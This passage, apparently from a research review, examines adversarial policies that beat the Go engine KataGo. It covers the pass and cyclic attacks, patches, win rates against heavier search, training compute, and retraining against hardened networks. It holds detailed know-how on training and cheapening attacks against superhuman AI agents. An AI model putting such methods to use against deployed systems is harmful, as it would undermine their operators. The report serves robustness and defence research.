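Wang and colleagues also trained one adversary against Latest and another against checkpoint 127, then tested each against both networks. At every number of victim visits they tried, each adversary did better against the network it was trained against, even when that was Latest, the stronger player. They conclude that different checkpoints have their own weaknesses.

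The cyclic-adversary's results are more mixed. Its early attacks on checkpoint 39 carried over poorly to checkpoint 127 and Latest. Its later attack on Latest also worked well against checkpoint 127, so these two networks seem to share the weakness it exploits. That attack worked less well against checkpoint 39, and the adversary's win rate against that network had already begun to fall at about 220 million steps.

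Pelrine's games suggest why. Wang and colleagues think checkpoint 39 played more defensive moves when far ahead but was no better at evaluating the traps. The adversary had to give up most of the board to set up its attack, so checkpoint 39 was soon far ahead. It then captured many of the stones the adversary had left in atari, even when other moves were worth more points, and some of these captures happened to save the large group. Human beginners also defend when they don't need to, because they can't tell when they are in danger. The adversary still won some games, which would be surprising if checkpoint 39 could evaluate the traps correctly.

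A weaker player can therefore be harder for a particular adversary to beat. This also limits the curriculum, because training against an easy victim helps against later ones only if the victims share a weakness or the adversary learns a more basic skill, such as how to capture a group.

### Would training fail without a curriculum?

Wang and colleagues give a good reason for using a curriculum, but they report no run without one. They also didn't compare different thresholds, and against patched victims they didn't test a curriculum that used only later checkpoints or only more visits. An adversary trained against patched Latest from the start might still learn to beat it, perhaps with more training.

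Starting from a trained network may reduce the need for easy opponents. The adversary that found the seki exploit in patched Latest started from checkpoint 63, which could already play Go, so its training run doesn't show how a randomly initialized network would do against the same victim.

Wang and colleagues later fine-tuned the cyclic-adversary against hardened networks. Against the newest one, continuing from a version already trained against an earlier hardened network gave a higher win rate than starting a new curriculum against the newest network at one visit. The earlier training evidently helped, but this compares only two curricula, and the adversary that continued may simply have had more training.

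The adversary's earlier training may also affect which version of an attack it finds. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a later adversary trained from an early version that didn't yet use the cyclic attack. After fine-tuning against a KataGo network that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training, it learned a variant of the cyclic attack called the "atari" attack. It won 81% of games against that network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4096.

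## The two attacks that training found

Training against ordinary KataGo networks first produced the pass-adversary. Wang and colleagues then patched the engine against early passing and repeated the training, which produced the cyclic-adversary.

### The pass attack

Wang and colleagues announced the first attack in November 2022 in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of their paper. The pass-adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo. It then scatters stones over KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture most of them. KataGo's estimated lead is so large that capturing them seems unnecessary, so it passes and leaves them on the board. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

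A made-up game with roughly average numbers shows what happens to the score. These games last 95 moves on average. Suppose the adversary is Black, and the players place 93 stones and then pass once each. Black has 28 stones around a corner with 85 empty points inside, and 19 stray stones elsewhere. White has 46 stones. Human players would remove the stray stones and give White everything outside the corner, so White would lead by 248 points to 113 before komi. Under the computer rules, the stray stones stay. Black gets 113 points for the corner and 19 for the stray stones, while White gets 46, one for each of its stones. The other 183 points are empty and connected to both colours, so neither player gets them, and Black wins by 86 points before komi.

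In 250 test games, Latest without search predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.3. It lost all 247 games in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. Over a larger sample, the pass-adversary won 99.9% of games.

The attack also works on smaller boards, but on boards up to 12 by 12 the adversary sometimes plays around the edge instead of mainly in one corner.

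The first version of the paper also reported wins against a victim that used search. The adversary won 80% of games when Latest had 32 visits, and up to 54% when Latest had 64, a setting at which the team then considered it comparable to the best human players. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the tests for the second version, with settings closer to those of real matches, the same adversary could no longer win at 32 visits or more. The first attack still beats KataGo's network very reliably when the network plays without search.

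### Did KataGo really lose?

Many Go players objected, as Lan and colleagues did, that the victim had won these games by any scoring method humans use. In a LessWrong thread also titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the user ChristianKl argued that KataGo's developers had built it for human players, who would find it annoying if it always played on to capture every dead stone. On this view, passing early is a good feature, and the adversary wins only because of a scoring technicality.

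Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules and was set to follow them. Its option for passing more readily was off, and most of the test games used KataGo's command for matches between engines, which doesn't support such options.

The victim also loses under the milder version of the computer rules that they used, which removes dead stones only from pass-alive areas. These areas stay safe even if their owner passes on every turn, and the victim's groups in the sample games were not yet that secure. One of the paper's authors pointed out in the thread that none of KataGo's area-scoring rule sets, which count stones as well as territory, would have given the victim the win.

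The same author went further and called the early pass a failure that KataGo's network "was trained to avoid". The network's policy head learns by imitating KataGo's searches, and with more search KataGo finds that passing loses. Another commenter doubted this, suggesting that large territories with many stray enemy stones may be so rare in self-play that the network had few chances to learn about them. The commenter also thought the weakness unimportant, because a little search fixes it and people seldom run KataGo with so few visits. Teaching the network to handle such positions might even weaken it elsewhere.

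The reply shows that passing was a mistake under the rules in force, but that doesn't make the mistake important to people who use KataGo, and a few dozen visits are enough to prevent it. If training had found only this attack, readers could fairly suspect that the method works only on engines with an odd habit at the end of the game. The author in the thread mentioned early results from attacks that did not depend on scoring. After the team released the second attack, a commenter in the thread noted that it made KataGo blunder very seriously in the middle of a game.

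### The patch and the weakness it created

Wang and colleagues wrote the patch partly to test whether passing caused the losses. They also wanted to improve the training by stopping later adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick, according to *Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of them work.

The patch changes KataGo's choice of move after the search has finished. It sets the probability of passing to zero unless the victim has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. It also prevents the victim from playing inside that territory. Without this rule, an engine that could not pass might fill in its own safe areas until the opponent could capture them.

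The pass-adversary lost all 1600 games against patched Latest without search, so its true win rate against that victim is probably below 0.3%. Together with the three games in which unpatched Latest didn't pass and won, this is convincing evidence that the early pass caused unpatched Latest's losses.

The patch has two disadvantages. It lengthened the average game against the pass-adversary from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game, because the victim has to keep playing long after the result is clear. It also relies on a hand-written algorithm for deciding which territory is safe, and other games may have weaknesses that nobody can describe with such an algorithm.

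The patch also hurts KataGo's play in seki, where passing can be the only good move. The adversary that started from an early KataGo checkpoint exploited this. Wang and colleagues show a position in which Black is ahead and a seki remains in one corner. With 128 visits, unpatched Latest passes as Black and wins by 8.5 points. Patched Latest cannot pass, so it plays into the seki and White captures its stones. White then wins by 25.5 points, a result 34 points worse for Black.

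The team discovered the problem only because that adversary kept setting up seki positions during training. Whoever wrote the patch would have had to think of seki to foresee it.

### A cyclic game, move by move

Training the cyclic-adversary from random weights against patched victims produced a more serious attack. In one win that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the adversary plays White against patched Latest, which at 1600 visits per move is well above human level.

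1. **Moves 1 to 19.** The adversary plays poorly from the start. Before move 10, the victim's estimate of its own chance of winning is already above 90%, and a strong human player in Black's seat would also have a large advantage.
2. **Move 20.** The adversary starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which a normal player would consider dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines. The victim therefore gains influence over the centre.
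3. **Move 74.** The adversary begins to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it gradually surrounds the victim's stones in the top left. The victim's group there loops round and connects to itself, so that it forms a ring.
4. **Move 189.** The victim makes the losing mistake. It could have saved the ring with one of several easy moves, which even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found. It plays elsewhere, and now the group can't escape. (The paper's text attributes this move to the adversary in one place, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and the text goes on to give the move the victim should have made.)
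5. **The next 109 moves.** The game continues, but the victim has no way to recover what it is about to lose.

Many of these steps help the later ones. The victim forms the ring by surrounding the small group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the victim's strength in the centre also makes it more willing to ignore the adversary's moves there, since a player can usually ignore an opponent safely in an area they control. The ring could probably survive if the victim answered just one of these moves at the right time.

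Because the victim loses a large group by ordinary capture, it would be behind under human scoring too.

The same analysis included ten games that the adversary lost to this victim. All ten contained a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, which the victim's network probably evaluates much like a complete one. In four games, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but played elsewhere and let it escape. In some of these games, the adversary's search wrongly predicted that the victim would not defend.

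In the other six games, the victim escaped by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. These moves are only weak evidence that it had detected the danger, because most of them were also normal ways to finish an easy win.

### Win rates against more and more search

The final cyclic-adversary used 600 visits per move in every test below. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each win rate.

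| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched Latest | no search | 1000 of 1000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Patched Latest | 4096 | | 95.7% | |
| Latest | 4096 | 973 of 1000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| Latest | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Latest | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 57–84% |

FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* gives the 95.7% figure without the number of games played, so that row has no interval. At 4096 visits, the adversary does about equally well against victims with and without the patch, although it trained only against patched ones. The cyclic attack therefore doesn't rely on a side effect of the patch, whereas the seki attack does.

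More search helps the victim, but the attack still wins most games. The drop from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance, but the further drop to 72% could easily be, since the last two figures each rest on only 50 games. The last row may also slightly overstate the attack's strength. To finish these games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran the million-visit victim on 10 parallel search threads and the ten-million-visit victim on 1024. For a given number of visits, using more threads tends to weaken an engine, so a single-threaded victim with ten million visits might have won more often.

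The adversary wins and loses by large margins. In FAR AI's sample games against patched Latest without search, it won by between 106.5 and 137.5 points. It lost two sample games at 4096 visits by 155.5 and 231.5 points, because it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes.

All these results are for a network from June 2022. KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training that December, according to FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training*, so later networks need separate tests.

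### How far simple attacks get

If a trivial program could do the same, training an adversary would hardly be worth the trouble. Wang and colleagues used their hard-coded opponents to check. There were four:

- Edge plays random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room.
- Spiral fills the same ring in a fixed counterclockwise order.
- Random plays any legal move with equal probability.
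- Mirror copies the victim's last move, reflected across a diagonal. If that point is occupied, it plays the nearest legal one.

Each of these programs answers a pass with a pass if that wins the game, so they can all benefit from the victim's early passes. Edge had the best result against Latest without search, winning 45% of its games as White, and checkpoint 127 lost every game to both Edge and Random. Because these programs have so little Go knowledge built in, their results show that part of the passing weakness was easy to find.

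But the simple opponents usually won only because of komi, the 6.5 extra points given to White, and they almost never won as Black. This is probably because their scattered stones leave both sides with little territory, so komi decides the game if the players have about the same number of stones on the board. The pass-adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points, because it also builds an undisputed corner. None of the four did well once the victim had the patch or at least four visits.

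The team also tried to copy the pass-adversary by hand. They succeeded only when KataGo's option for passing more readily was on, and it was off in the experiments. The adversary's basic plan is easy to understand, but getting Latest to pass at the wrong time apparently takes more precision than a person can easily manage. The trained network may have learned which arrangements of stones trigger the pass.

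A hand-made board position inspired the project. In it, Black has several separate columns of stones and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two. Otherwise, Black connects any pair. Once all the columns are connected, Black has surrounded a large white group and can capture it. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40% of the games, because a single missed reply ruins the plan.

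This confirms that a person can design a position that a strong engine handles badly, but it doesn't count as an attack here because nobody has to reach the position by playing. The cyclic-adversary had to find a kind of position that KataGo misjudges and get KataGo to help build it from an empty board. The simple opponents do neither against a patched victim.

### Other engines and human players

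An attack learned against one engine might depend on quirks of that engine's weights. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic-adversary zero-shot (without further training) against two other open-source AlphaZero-style engines, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits per move and Leela Zero used up to 40,000. At these settings, both won more than half their games against Latest at 128 visits, so the team considered them superhuman.

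| Opponent | Cyclic-adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | 2.7–11.6% |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | 1.2–8.0% |

These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such engines, and the adversary is far weaker than those players. Its search also still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and these predictions must often have been wrong for the other engines. The 13 wins suggest that all three engines share the weakness, while the details of the adversary's play are suited to KataGo. An adversary trained against Leela Zero would probably do better, but the team did not train one.

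A person can adjust to an opponent without retraining. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned to carry out the cyclic attack himself, with no help from a computer during play. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, a setting at which top professionals normally can't win. His plan has the same parts as the adversary's:

1. Build a small group that the engine will want to surround, and let it close the ring.
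2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the engine defends.
4. Meanwhile, keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In his game against KataGo, the inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, he had made it advantageous for KataGo to fill the gap in the ring, and by move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, after it could no longer save the stones.

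Pelrine also played JBXKata005, an independent bot based on KataGo and the strongest one available on the KGS server at the time. He won 14 of 15 games, which puts his true win rate between 68% and 99.8%. He then won every game in which he gave the bot a head start of 3, 5 or 9 stones. With nine extra stones, the bot already surrounded the area where he wanted to place his inner group, which made the ring slightly harder to set up. By move 141, he had completed the encirclement, but it had several gaps, and the bot could easily have saved its group or captured important stones. It did neither, and he captured the ring.

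These wins are stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the zero-shot results, because Pelrine won with only a rough version of the plan and could not query the engines' networks to find the exact moves that would fool them. The evidence that a weak player can beat KataGo comes from the cyclic-adversary itself, not from Pelrine's wins, since he is an expert and had to keep up with the engines elsewhere on the board.

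## How much compute the attack needs

Training the cyclic-adversary took about a hundred times as much compute as training the pass-adversary. Wang and colleagues measured both in V100 GPU-days, each a day of work by one Nvidia V100 chip, and estimated their victim's training compute in the same unit.

| Network | V100 GPU-days | Share of Latest's compute | Training games | Share of Latest's games |
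|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 91,800 | 0.16% |
| Cyclic-adversary | 2223.2 | 14.0% | 1.01 million | 1.8% |
| Latest | at least 15,881 | 100% | 56.6 million | 100% |

They trained the adversaries on other Nvidia chips and converted the totals by measuring how fast each chip generated training games, the most expensive part of the work. For the cyclic-adversary, the conversion looks like this:

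| Chip | Days used | V100 GPU-days per day | V100 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 61.8 | 1.07 | 66 |
| A6000 | 348.6 | 1.70 | 594 |
| A100, 40 GB | 299.7 | 2.84 | 852 |
| A100, 80 GB | 222.9 | 3.19 | 711 |

Training the pass-adversary needed only 12 days on a single A6000 workstation card, so an individual could afford to repeat that attack. Training the cyclic-adversary would have taken about three and a half years on the same card.

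These conversions depend on the software setup as well as the chip. Tseng and colleagues found that an H100, a newer and much more powerful chip, generated only 0.37 times as much training data per day as an A6000, because they had not tuned their setup for it.

### What more training bought

Earlier versions of the cyclic-adversary already did well against patched Latest at 4096 visits, a setting far above human level:

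| V100 GPU-days | Share of Latest's compute | Win rate at 4096 victim visits |
|---|---|---|
| 749.6 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1206.2 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2223.2 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

Almost half of the compute went into raising the win rate by the last 1.7 percentage points, and that gain may be due to chance. Each version's point on the paper's training curve is based on 50 games. If 94% means 47 wins out of 50, the true win rate could be from about 83% to 99%.

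The later training presumably helped more against victims that search longer, since the curriculum went on to 131,072 visits. It is hard to tell how much of the extra compute was needed to beat victims with a million visits or more, because there is no win rate for the 1206-day version against them. But an attacker who only wanted to beat a superhuman Go engine could have stopped training after about half the compute.

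### Where the victim's figure comes from

Nobody measured the full cost of training Latest, because volunteers did much of the work on their own machines. Wang and colleagues started from the part that KataGo's developers had documented, an earlier run on private hardware. It used 28 V100s for 14 days, then 36 for 24 days, then 46 for 119 days:

14 × 28 + 24 × 36 + 119 × 46 = 6730 GPU-days

The strongest network from that run had trained on 1,229,425,124 rows of data, and Latest had trained on 2,898,845,681. Assuming that every row cost the same to produce, Latest's training took

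6730 × 2,898,845,681 / 1,229,425,124 ≈ 15,869 GPU-days

The paper reports 15,881. The difference is less than 0.1%, and dividing by the row count of checkpoint 127 removes it, so the paper's calculation may have used that count.

Wang and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound because the volunteers' training rows probably took more compute to produce. The private run began with small networks, while the volunteers used only networks with 40 blocks or more. The volunteers' games also used more search, with 1500 visits for a full search and 250 for a quick one, compared with at most 1000 and 200 in the private run.

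KataGo's cache could undermine this argument. The engine stores its network's evaluations and reuses them when a search reaches the same position again, either because it searched that position on the previous turn or because different move orders lead to it. David Wu told the team that this typically saves 20% to 50% of a search's compute. If KataGo reused far more evaluations in the volunteers' games than in the earlier ones, the volunteers' rows might have taken less compute after all.

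A later estimate by Tseng and colleagues helps show how serious this problem is. They took the compute per row from the last 118.5 days of the private run, when it was already using large networks, and added 25% for the deeper search. On that basis, a volunteer's row took about 1.64 times as much compute as the private run's average row, and Latest's training took 21,681 GPU-days. If the cache saved only 20% of the compute in the private run but 50% in the volunteers' games, a volunteer's row would take 0.5/0.8 as much compute as estimated, or about 1.02 times the private average. The lower bound would therefore just hold in the worst case in Wu's range, if the other assumptions are right.

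Training the cyclic-adversary took 14% as much compute as training Latest, or 10% using the higher estimate for Latest. Both percentages are imprecise, but they support the claim that the attack took a small fraction of the victim's training compute.

### Why so much compute bought so few games

The cyclic-adversary used 14% as much compute as Latest but played less than 2% as many games. Dividing compute by games gives about 190 seconds of V100 time per game for the cyclic-adversary, 24 for KataGo's self-play and 19 for the pass-adversary. The cyclic-adversary's games took more compute because its victims searched heavily towards the end of the curriculum, and each visit in the search requires roughly one evaluation of the victim's network.

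The compute needed also depends on the size of the victim's network. One evaluation takes 0.7 billion operations for the adversary's network, 16.8 billion for checkpoint 127's and 33.4 billion for Latest's. Multiplying these by the number of visits gives a rough estimate of the compute each player uses per move. In the table, half of the adversary's 600 visits are again assumed to evaluate the victim's network, and the cache is ignored.

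| Victim | Adversary's search (trillion operations) | Victim's move (trillion operations) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 39, no search | 0.42 | less than 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Checkpoint 127, no search | 5.3 | 0.02 | 5.3 |
| Latest, no search | 10.2 | 0.03 | 10.3 |
| Latest, 256 visits | 10.2 | 8.6 | 18.8 |
| Latest, 4096 visits | 10.2 | 137 | 147 |
| Latest, 131,072 visits | 10.2 | 4378 | 4388 |

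Even before the victim starts to search, moving the victim from checkpoint 39 to Latest makes a pair of moves take 24 times as much compute, because nearly all of the adversary's search goes into predicting the victim's replies.

The victim's search uses less compute than the adversary's until the victim reaches about 300 visits, so increasing the victim's visits from 1 to 256 less than doubles the total compute. Increasing them from 256 to 131,072 multiplies the total by more than 200.

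According to Tseng and colleagues, the first version of the cyclic-adversary that could beat Latest playing without search had trained for 227 million steps and used 164 GPU-days, which is 42% of the final number of steps but only 7% of the final compute. The pass-adversary's compute grew linearly with its training steps because none of its victims searched.

An attacker can save compute by training longer against victims that search less before moving on to ones that search more. Tseng and colleagues usually moved an adversary to the next victim when its win rate reached 75%, but they raised this threshold to 90% once the victim had about 512 visits. An adversary learns less from games against a victim it nearly always beats, but they judged that the lower compute per game more than made up for this.

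### The cost of playing

The adversary needs the training compute only once. After that, it uses 600 visits per move however much its victim searches. The largest search it played against was ten million visits per move by Latest, which takes about 33,000 times as many operations as the adversary's search. This is about twice the ratio of visits, because half of the adversary's visits use its own small network.

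If Latest takes an hour for such a move, the 300 evaluations of its network in the adversary's search would take about a tenth of a second at the same speed. A defender relying on more search to stop the attack would therefore use far more compute per move than the attacker and still lose most games.

The attack also kept working against victims using ten million visits, 76 times as many as the strongest victim in the training curriculum. If the adversary had needed to train against that much search, each game would have taken about 76 times as much compute as a game in the final stage.

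An attacker can reuse the trained network in any number of games, or avoid using compute by learning the strategy from game records, as Pelrine did. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could also develop an attack on an open-source engine and use it against a closed one.

### What the percentages leave out

The 2223.2 GPU-days cover one successful training run. They exclude the team's earlier experiments against checkpoint 469, the run that produced the seki attack, and the adversaries trained to compare checkpoints. They also exclude the 20.4 GPU-days for the pass-adversary, although its attack led the team to write the patch. The victim's figure similarly excludes the two other major runs that KataGo's developers had completed before the one that led to Latest.

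Reported compute can also exclude waste within a run. In one of their later runs, Tseng and colleagues played too few games in parallel, which left the chips underused. The run took 703 GPU-days, but they report 238, their estimate for the same run with better settings. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a new attacker should expect to lose some compute to similar mistakes.

The largest omission from the compute figure is the work KataGo's developers had already done. They had published their code and networks from throughout KataGo's training, so Wang and colleagues had victims ranging from very weak to very strong. An attacker who had to train those victims would need most of the compute used to train KataGo before starting on the adversary. If an engine had only one published network, the attacker could still vary the number of visits, but the easiest victim would be that network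 without search.

The adversary also used KataGo's training method and hand-designed inputs. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo's improvements make it several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier systems such as ELF OpenGo. With a less efficient training program, the same attack would have needed much more compute.

The attack's compute as a percentage of the victim's also depends on how much compute the victim's developers used. The original KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, which was already superhuman, after only 513 V100 GPU-days of training. Training the cyclic-adversary took more than four times as much compute, enough to train a superhuman Go engine from scratch, so the amount is small only in comparison with what was used to train Latest.

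That comparison still matters because an ordinary engine trained with a similar budget would probably do badly against Latest. On the earlier ratings, the best network of the original KataGo paper is rated about 3561 with 1600 visits, and Latest is rated 4500 with 512. The older network should therefore win about one game in 200. Four times as much training would improve it, but winning 97.3% of games through general strength would require a lead of about 620 points over Latest. The cyclic-adversary reached that win rate at 4096 victim visits while losing to amateurs.

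A fair comparison of two victims' robustness needs the absolute cost of the attacks as well as their cost as a percentage of each victim's training budget, because training costs for the same game can differ greatly. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) compares two programs for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. At 2025 prices, training DeepNash would cost roughly $3 million to $4.5 million, while training the newer Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. A hypothetical $1,000 attack would cost about 0.03% of DeepNash's training budget and more than 12.5% of Ataraxos's, but that difference would not show which program is easier to beat.

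### Cheaper ways to train an adversary

Most of the compute goes into running the victim, so a smaller adversary network would save little. In games where the victim doesn't search, a small network may be all the attacker needs. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and tests fixed versions of it by training best-response agents against them. A compact network was enough for these agents, because a fixed opponent turns the game into a one-player problem. They won only about 0.25 units per round against the program's later versions, though a better-trained agent might have won more.

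*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that exploiters succeeded 90% to 96% of the time against frozen policies from three training methods. The exploiters were trained with proximal policy optimization, the method Gleave and colleagues used on simulated robots, and did no tree search. This result doesn't show that the same approach would find a trap deep enough to beat a Go engine that searches thousands of positions.

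Running the victim fewer times would help more. *SEBA* (2025) attacks agents that act on camera images by altering the images. It first trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see next, and uses it to generate artificial experience, so the attacker needs fewer queries to the real victim. Go's rules already determine the next position after each move, so the attacker only needs a way to predict the victim's reply using little compute. A-MCTS-VM is meant to learn this prediction but has not been tested.

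Based on the table of operations, if a network as small as the adversary's could predict Latest's replies, the adversary's search would drop from 10.2 trillion operations per move to 0.42 trillion. Against a victim with 131,072 visits, this would barely reduce the total, because the victim's own moves account for nearly all of it. To reduce the total much, the attacker would also have to replace the victim with the predictor in most training games. The adversary might then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes instead of the victim's, so it would still need regular games against the real engine.

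Another approach is to learn more from each game. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an attacker against a fixed victim while adapting the attacker's reward, and focuses on critical states, where a bad action by the victim does unusually large damage. This could suit the cyclic attack, in which one missed defence usually decides a game of several hundred moves. However, a reward designed around known critical positions might steer the adversary towards attacks that people already understand.

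As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of any of these ideas against a Go engine. The best evidence that compute can be saved in Go comes from Tseng and colleagues, who fine-tuned one adversary for 293 GPU-days on a coarse curriculum and another for 1,098 GPU-days on a finer one. The adversary trained with less compute did better at high visit counts, even against the network that the other had trained to beat. They suspect that the long curriculum slowed the second adversary down, but also that this adversary happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

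## Retraining the adversary against hardened engines

The cyclic-adversary beat networks that had never trained against its attack. In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding ring-shaped groups to the engine's training. Researchers have since retrained the adversary against the resulting networks and against others hardened with extra training or a new design meant to resist the attack.

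### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

David Wu selected positions from games that the cyclic-adversary had played during its training and evaluation. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, in which the same ring had a different number of liberties or eyes. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from such positions. KataGo still played both sides, so the network could learn what happens to a ring under attack without playing against the adversary. Wu later added arrangements that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

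Wang and colleagues found that the last 60-block network from before the change, playing at 200 visits, lost all 50 of its games against the cyclic-adversary. Against the 60-block network of May 2023, the same adversary won 118 of 2000 games (5.9%) when the victim didn't search and none of 400 when it did, so its true win rate against the searching victim was probably below 1%. Networks of three designs improved at about the same rate per row of training data.

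A tiny share of unusual games was therefore enough to stop this adversary. But the adversary's weights were fixed while KataGo learned, and a real attacker could resume training.

### How a warm start works

A warm start begins training from a network that has already learned something instead of from random weights. Tseng and colleagues did it like this:

1. They copied the old adversary's weights into the new run.
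2. They also copied its training history, because the size of the window of recent rows depends on it. Without the history, the window would start at only 250,000 rows, and the network would overfit, meaning that it would memorise them instead of learning general patterns.
3. They set the new victim to a low number of visits, at which the old adversary could still win some games.
4. They trained by victim-play and raised the victim's visits whenever the adversary won often enough. New games gradually pushed the old ones out of the window.

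The victim's visit count has to start low, as one of their runs shows. They moved an adversary on to a new victim at 64 visits, where it won 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. Training for longer against an intermediate checkpoint of the same victim raised its win rate only to 5%. Restarting at 4 visits worked much better, and they estimate that the detour wasted 420 GPU-days. In another run, even going from 4 visits to 8 was too large a step, so they raised the count one visit at a time.

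A hardened victim with almost no search is a useful first opponent because it still makes the old mistakes. Every victim that Tseng and colleagues hardened themselves remained vulnerable at one visit.

### The first retrained adversary

Wang and colleagues continued the cyclic-adversary's training against an earlier hardened 60-block network, raising the network's visits from 32 to 1600. They then switched to the May 2023 network, starting again at 32 visits and increasing to 2048. This took 1154.9 GPU-days, about half as much as the original training.

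| Victim | Victim's visits | Win rate before retraining | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4096 | | 47% (188 of 400) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| Latest | 4096 before; not stated after | 97.3% (973 of 1000) | 55.8% (212 of 380) |

The result at 100,000 visits is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing a ring, but the ring had moved from a corner to the middle of one side. Retraining against the new victim also made the adversary much worse against the old one, Latest.

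The adversary's win rate against the May 2023 network was still rising when a conference deadline ended the run. Wang and colleagues guessed from "rough eyeballing" of the curve that the win rate might pass 90% at 4096 visits after about 10,000 GPU-days of retraining, nearly 40% of the compute used to train the victim.

This guess may have been too pessimistic. Two crashes had disrupted the run, and Tseng and colleagues later made faster progress starting from the same adversary. With 293 more GPU-days, they reached a 75% win rate at 4096 visits against a KataGo network from May 2024, which had 4.7 times as much training on data that included cyclic positions. The victims had different designs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that extrapolating from one training curve is unreliable.

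### The later attacks

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later KataGo networks, a network they had hardened over nine rounds (v9), and a vision transformer. In the table, the "early checkpoint" is the cyclic-adversary after 227 million steps, before it began using rings. The "May 2023 adversary" is the one Wang and colleagues had retrained. The GPU-days include training the starting checkpoint.

| Adversary | Starting checkpoint | Victim | Victim's visits | Win rate | Total GPU-days | Share of victim's compute |
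|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| continuous-adversary | May 2023 adversary | KataGo, December 2023 | 4096 | 65% | 4476 | 13% |
| | | | 65,536 | 27% | | |
| gift-adversary | early checkpoint | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 1861 | 6% |
| big-adversary | May 2023 adversary | KataGo, May 2024 | 4096 | 75% | 3671 | 9% |
| | | | 65,536 | 56% | | |
| a9 | a8, from the previous round | v9 | 4096 | 59% | 7337 | 26% |
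| | | | 65,536 | 42% | | |
| atari-adversary | early checkpoint | v9 | 512 | 81% | 1401 | 5% |
| | | | 4096 | 4% | | |
| stall-adversary | cyclic-adversary | v9 | 512 | 91% | 2434 | 9% |
| | | | 4096 | 5% | | |
| ViT-adversary | cyclic-adversary | vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 2632 | 467% |

These shares use the higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, so the original cyclic attack's share is 10% instead of 14%. The paper gives 41,511 GPU-days for the May 2024 network, but its own formula gives about 38,340. With the lower figure, big-adversary's share would be nearly 10%.

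### New positions and new attacks on KataGo

KataGo's December 2023 network had 3.3 times as much training on data with cyclic positions as the May 2023 one. Tseng and colleagues trained continuous-adversary against KataGo checkpoints released over several months, switching to newer ones as they came out. The adversary learned to build nearly the same arrangement inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer arrangements that worked, so the adversary had to be more exact.

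In February 2024, Wu added positions from continuous-adversary and gift-adversary to KataGo's training. By May, continuous-adversary's win rate at 4096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Gift-adversary had won 91% of games at 512 visits but now lost all 200. KataGo had taken several hundred million training steps to learn to resist the original adversary, and it learned to resist continuous-adversary faster.

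Tseng and colleagues then trained big-adversary, named after its large, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against at most 1024 visits. They stopped the run because games against a victim with more search were starting to require too much compute, though the adversary's win rate had not levelled off. It also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for continuous-adversary.

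Pelrine, the Go expert, tried to copy these attacks without a computer's help. Against the hardened December 2023 network at 512 visits, he needed more than 20 attempts to win with continuous-adversary's plan. With big-adversary's plan, he won on his third attempt, even though the network was using 4096 visits. Big-adversary's plan calls for a large ring, which is easier for a person to build than the exact pattern that continuous-adversary's plan requires.

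### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to wait for someone to find an attack before they could add positions from it. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by alternately training the victim and the adversary, starting with Latest and the cyclic-adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against the frozen adversary, then trained the adversary against the new, frozen victim. The victims are named v1 to v9, and the adversaries a1 to a9.

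The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget how to play ordinary Go. Self-play games yield twice as many training rows, so only about 10% of the rows came from games against the adversary, though this was still far more than in KataGo's training run. The extra training reduced v9's strength slightly. At 4096 visits, its estimated rating was 107 points below that of Latest, and it lost 66% of its games against Latest.

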